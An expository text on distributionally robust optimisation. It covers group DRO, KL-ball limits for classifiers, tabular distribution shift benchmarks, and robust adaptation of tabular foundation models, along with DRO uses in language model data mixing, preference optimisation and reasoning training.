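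Prediction is simpler than control because a predictor's output doesn't affect which case it sees next. Its errors can't lead it into unfamiliar states, and it has nothing to explore. Tests on prediction tasks can therefore show whether an ambiguity set covers a real change and how much the protection lowers average performance, but not how errors build up over many steps.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

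Most of this work uses group DRO, in which the ambiguity set contains all mixtures of a list of groups. The learner gives each group g a weight w_g. At each training step it measures the group's average loss ℓ_g and updates the weight:

$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\lambda\ell_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\lambda\ell_h}},$$

where λ is a step size. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. This is the same exponential tilt as in the formula for a KL ball, but it applies to whole groups instead of single outcomes.

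Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and λ = 0.5. The update multiplies the weights by e^0.1 and e^0.6, so they become 0.38 and 0.62 after rescaling. If the losses stay the same, the next update raises the second weight to 0.73. The second group therefore keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the level of the first group's.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to large neural networks and found that it often failed at first. One task was to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photos, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. With the usual training settings, networks trained with group DRO classified only about 41% of blond men correctly, about the same as networks trained the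 ordinary way.

The reason is that a large network can fit its training photos perfectly. Every group then has a training loss close to zero, so the method has no high-loss group to give more weight to, even though the network still does badly on new photos of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues prevented the perfect fit by penalizing large network weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO classified about 87% of blond men correctly, compared with 38% for ordinary training, while its average accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower. Across two image tasks and one language task, accuracy on the worst group improved by 10 to 40 percentage points.

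Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two much simpler methods. They either discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, or gave the smaller groups a fixed higher weight. Neither method searches for a worst case, but both performed about as well as group DRO and other specialised methods on the standard tests, and they trained faster. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. For example, a designer who can measure accuracy on blond men can pick a model that does well on them, however it was trained.

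In all of these tests, the test data contained the same groups as the training data. The results therefore apply to a deployment environment where blond men are more common, but not to one with people unlike any in the training photos.

### Why a KL set can leave a classifier unchanged

A designer without a list of groups might instead use a KL ball around the training data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that for classification this may change nothing. Their results also cover χ² divergence and related measures.

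The simplest result is about the error rate. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so a shift in the distribution can raise the error rate only by moving probability from cases the classifier gets right to cases it gets wrong. The worst-case error rate depends only on the original rate and the radius, just as the worst-case crash rate on the bridge depended only on the nominal 1%. With a radius of 0.1 nats, an error rate of 5% can rise to 17.3% and one of 10% to 25.7%. A larger radius raises both figures but never reverses their order, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error, unless the radius is so large that the worst case reaches 100%.

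The error rate is hard to minimise directly, so in practice learners minimise a smoother loss that also depends on the classifier's confidence. Hu and colleagues further prove that, with such a loss, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier if the learner knows the true training distribution and can use any function. They also show that if the data and the model are limited, any solution that robust training reaches is also a possible solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. For simple models with a convex loss, that solution is the best one for both problems.

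The argument about error rates doesn't apply to the delivery robot, because the robot's losses take three values and the detour's loss is certain. But something similar can happen in other decisions, such as the newspaper seller's. Li and colleagues note that a Wasserstein ball with no restriction on demand leads to the same order as the nominal distribution. This is because the worst case adds the same amount to the expected loss of every order.

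Groups avoid the problem by restricting nature. Suppose 95% of cases belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority.

| Classifier | Error in the majority | Error in the minority | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% | 4.4% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% |

Ordinary training selects A. So does a KL ball around individual cases, at any radius that keeps A's worst-case error below 100%, because weight can shift toward B's mistakes as easily as toward A's. Group DRO selects B, because it allows only the size of the minority to change. To get a different classifier, the designer has to specify what kind of change to expect.

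Evidence on real data is mixed. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) reported that robust training without group labels often improved results for unknown subpopulations. *DORO* (2021) found that DRO performed relatively poorly and gave unstable results on large real-world tasks, partly because of outliers such as mislabeled examples. A steeper loss could explain both findings, because it gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. This helps if those examples belong to a neglected group and does harm if they are errors in the data.

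### New schools, hospitals and states

Tests on places or populations missing from the training data are harder. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collected 15 tasks that require a yes-or-no prediction from a table of data. For example, a model might learn from pupils at some schools and predict the answers of pupils at others, or learn from hospital patients with some types of insurance and make predictions for patients with another type. The best ordinary models lost 34 percentage points of accuracy at the new schools, but only 1.25 points when predicting incomes in a new region.

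Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including group DRO and robust training with a χ² set. None consistently beat tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees and are a standard choice for such data. Some robust methods had a smaller accuracy gap between the old and new environments, but mostly because they were less accurate in the old one. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 81% to 79% has a smaller gap than one whose accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, but it is less accurate in both environments.

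Group DRO had labelled groups here too, but it was tested on a different group from those it was trained on. Its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the known schools, so it doesn't cover a school unlike any of them. The comparison also partly reflected differences between model types, because the robust methods used simple neural networks while the strongest ordinary methods used trees. A few exploratory tests that combined robust training with better networks gave similar results.

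Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined what had changed between environments. The mix of people may differ, for instance because one state has an older population. The relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome may also differ, so that two people with the same age, education and job have different chances of a high income in different states. To separate the two, the researchers compared how well a model performed in each place on the kinds of people found in both. If it does worse on them in the new place, the relationship has changed.

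One study found 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80% of them, the main cause was a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, a model trained on Californian census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and the changed relationship accounted for 89% of the fall.

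How useful accuracy in the training environment is for choosing a model depends on what changes in the new environment. Gardner and colleagues found that models with high accuracy in the training environment also tended to have high accuracy in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across their tasks. Liu and colleagues found that this pattern was much weaker when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. Accuracy in California explained 19% of the variation in accuracy between models in Puerto Rico and, for predicting traffic accidents, 4% of the variation in Oregon. It explained 84% in a test where the researchers changed mainly the mix of ages.

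Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations. The ranking of methods varied across pairs of environments, and DRO methods' results depended heavily on their settings. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2026), covers 45 methods, eight datasets and 172 pairs of environments, and again finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reported that, in a separate analysis of 10,000 DRO models, switching to decision trees made a much larger difference than changing the ambiguity set's distance or radius. The effect of the ambiguity set was also inconsistent. It could improve predictions of who had public health insurance but not predictions of income, even when models were judged by their accuracy in the worst state.

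### Robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models produced better results in October 2026. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. To make a prediction, such a model compares the new case with labelled cases from the user's own data and gives some of them more weight than others.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, found that attention in the tabular foundation model TabPFN-3 often went to the wrong cases. In a simulation where two small groups each made up 5% of the data, only 23% of the attention from a typical small-group case went to cases in its own group. After Kim and colleagues adjusted the 8,320 parameters that control this attention, about 0.016% of the model, the share rose to 56%.

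They made the adjustment with group DRO but without group labels. They formed the groups by taking the training cases that shared a correct answer and clustering them by the model's internal representations. A second version divided the data into subsets, used each to make predictions, and planned for the worst mixture of those predictions within a set limit. It also allowed for small changes in the inputs.

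The table shows their results. Each entry gives the average accuracy over groups, followed by the accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Five standard datasets | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 72.9% / 46.0% | 79.1% / 66.1% | 78.2% / 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3, unadjusted | 73.8% / 47.9% | 79.6% / 66.8% | 78.2% / 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% / 48.0% | 79.8% / 67.5% | 78.1% / 64.3% |
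| Robust, estimated groups | 79.3% / 72.6% | 79.2% / 71.1% | 78.5% / 68.3% |
| Robust, mixed predictions | 79.1% / 69.3% | 80.0% / 71.2% | 79.2% / 71.9% |

The gain seems to come from the robust objective itself. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with the ordinary objective, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% for the robust version with estimated groups. Four other foundation models also improved.

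The large gains on the five datasets may partly reflect an imbalance between answers. Each test group shared a characteristic, such as sex, and a correct answer, so a model that rarely gives the less common answer does badly in every group for which that answer is correct. The method estimates groups separately for each answer, which gives the rare answer more weight. Balancing the answers might therefore achieve part of the gain. The average in the table counts every group equally, so it can rise even if a model becomes less accurate on a typical case.

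The last column has the only tests in new places, which use three pairs of states. Adaptation with estimated groups raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.6% to 69.7% for a model trained in Arizona and tested in Massachusetts, and from 59.1% to 68.8% for one trained in Michigan and tested in Arizona. But it lowered that accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4% for a model trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan. It also lowered it within Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9%. The unadjusted model's worst-group accuracy was highest there, so there was less to gain. A robust method can lower the worst group's accuracy if the groups it estimates don't match the ones in the test.

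### Choosing training data for language models

Language models learn from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and their developers have to decide how much of each to use. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues took an early robust approach in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), treating topics as groups. They trained a model on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news, then tested it only on reviews. Robust training lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. The mixture changed between training and testing, but the training data already included reviews.

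*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to choose the data mixture. The groups are the sources in a dataset, such as the 22 in the Pile. The method trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model with group DRO. The group weights, averaged over that second run, become the mixture for a much larger model. Because some text, such as random strings in code, is hard for any model to predict, the method measures each group's loss relative to the reference model's. This makes the objective closer to regret than to loss.

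Xie and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mixture. Its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources that now had less weight. If the method had only protected the worst source, predictions for some others should have become worse. The gain therefore looks more like an improvement in learning than protection against a change of environment. The default mixture may also have been an easy baseline to beat.

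Later comparisons support this doubt. *Aioli* (2024) compared several methods for choosing mixtures, including DoReMi, on small models. None of the methods consistently produced models that predicted text better than models trained on equal amounts from every source. This resembles Idrissi and colleagues' finding that balancing the groups can do as well as searching for the worst one. *RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on random mixtures and fits a formula that predicts which mixture will work best. It matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation and without a worst-case objective.

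### Preferences and reasoning

After this first stage of training, developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If most of the judgements come from one group, a model trained in the ordinary way will mostly learn that group's preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) used group DRO to address this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. In their main experiment with real opinions, the groups were people from five countries who had answered the same kind of survey questions. The robust version of the training method had lower loss and higher accuracy than the non-robust version for the country where the model did worst. The test used the same five countries, so it doesn't show how the model would do in other countries.

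*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wasserstein or KL ball around the preference data instead of groups. In one experiment, the researchers generated preferences from a mixture of two scoring rules, trained models on them, and tested the models with the rules in different proportions. The robust models' scores held up better than those of models trained with ordinary preference optimisation. The researchers constructed this shift, which changed only the balance between two known rules. Real preferences may change in ways that neither rule captures.

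Group DRO can also direct reinforcement learning towards harder problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 reasoning problems. The baseline was GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above that problem's average. GRPO treats all problems equally. Panaganti and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and regrouped them as the model improved.

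One method gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Another keeps the total number of attempts the same but makes more of them on problems where results vary most. In separate tests, the first method raised the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to the baseline, depending on the size of the model, and the second raised it by 9% to 11%. For example, a 10% relative gain would be a rise from 50% to 55%.

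These groups don't represent environments in which someone might use the model. A strict worst-case objective would also train the model poorly, because it would concentrate on problems the model never solves. Every attempt at such a problem gets the same score, so none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The loss that sets the weights isn't a direct measure of failure either, since GRPO rescales the scores for each problem to average zero. Both the training and the main tests used mathematical reasoning, so the gains are evidence of more efficient learning, but little evidence of how well the models would perform on a new kind of task.

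### Knowing what will change

The gains are most reliable when the designer knows which groups or features will change. In Namkoong's tests, the designer chose which features of the data the method allowed to change. In one test, a model predicted public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and then in Louisiana, where the relationship between income and coverage had changed the most. Accuracy varied a lot with the choice of features, even though the method was otherwise the same.

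Without such a restriction, the worst-case distribution used to train the model may not resemble any real place. Namkoong compared the worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained in California with data from real states, and found that they didn't match. He then trained tree ensembles on a worst-case distribution from a KL set. Their accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but their accuracy across states generally dropped a lot.

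Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated shop that sells two products. Running out of the second product is more expensive, so the robust method orders extra stock of it. This method had lower losses than the ordinary method when demand rose mainly for the second product. When demand rose mainly for the first, it did about as well at a small radius and increasingly badly at larger ones. If the direction of the change was random, the robust method still tended to have lower losses for large changes, because it prevented the more expensive shortages. A designer who knows which errors cause the largest losses can therefore benefit from robustness without knowing exactly what will change.

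A small sample from the new environment can help identify the change. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to Californian data and another to Puerto Rican data, then looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were largely university-educated people working full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Namkoong points out that many of these jobs depend on language, and that California and Puerto Rico have different official languages. The original data didn't record how well people spoke English. When Liu and colleagues added this feature, the Californian model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7% with ordinary training.
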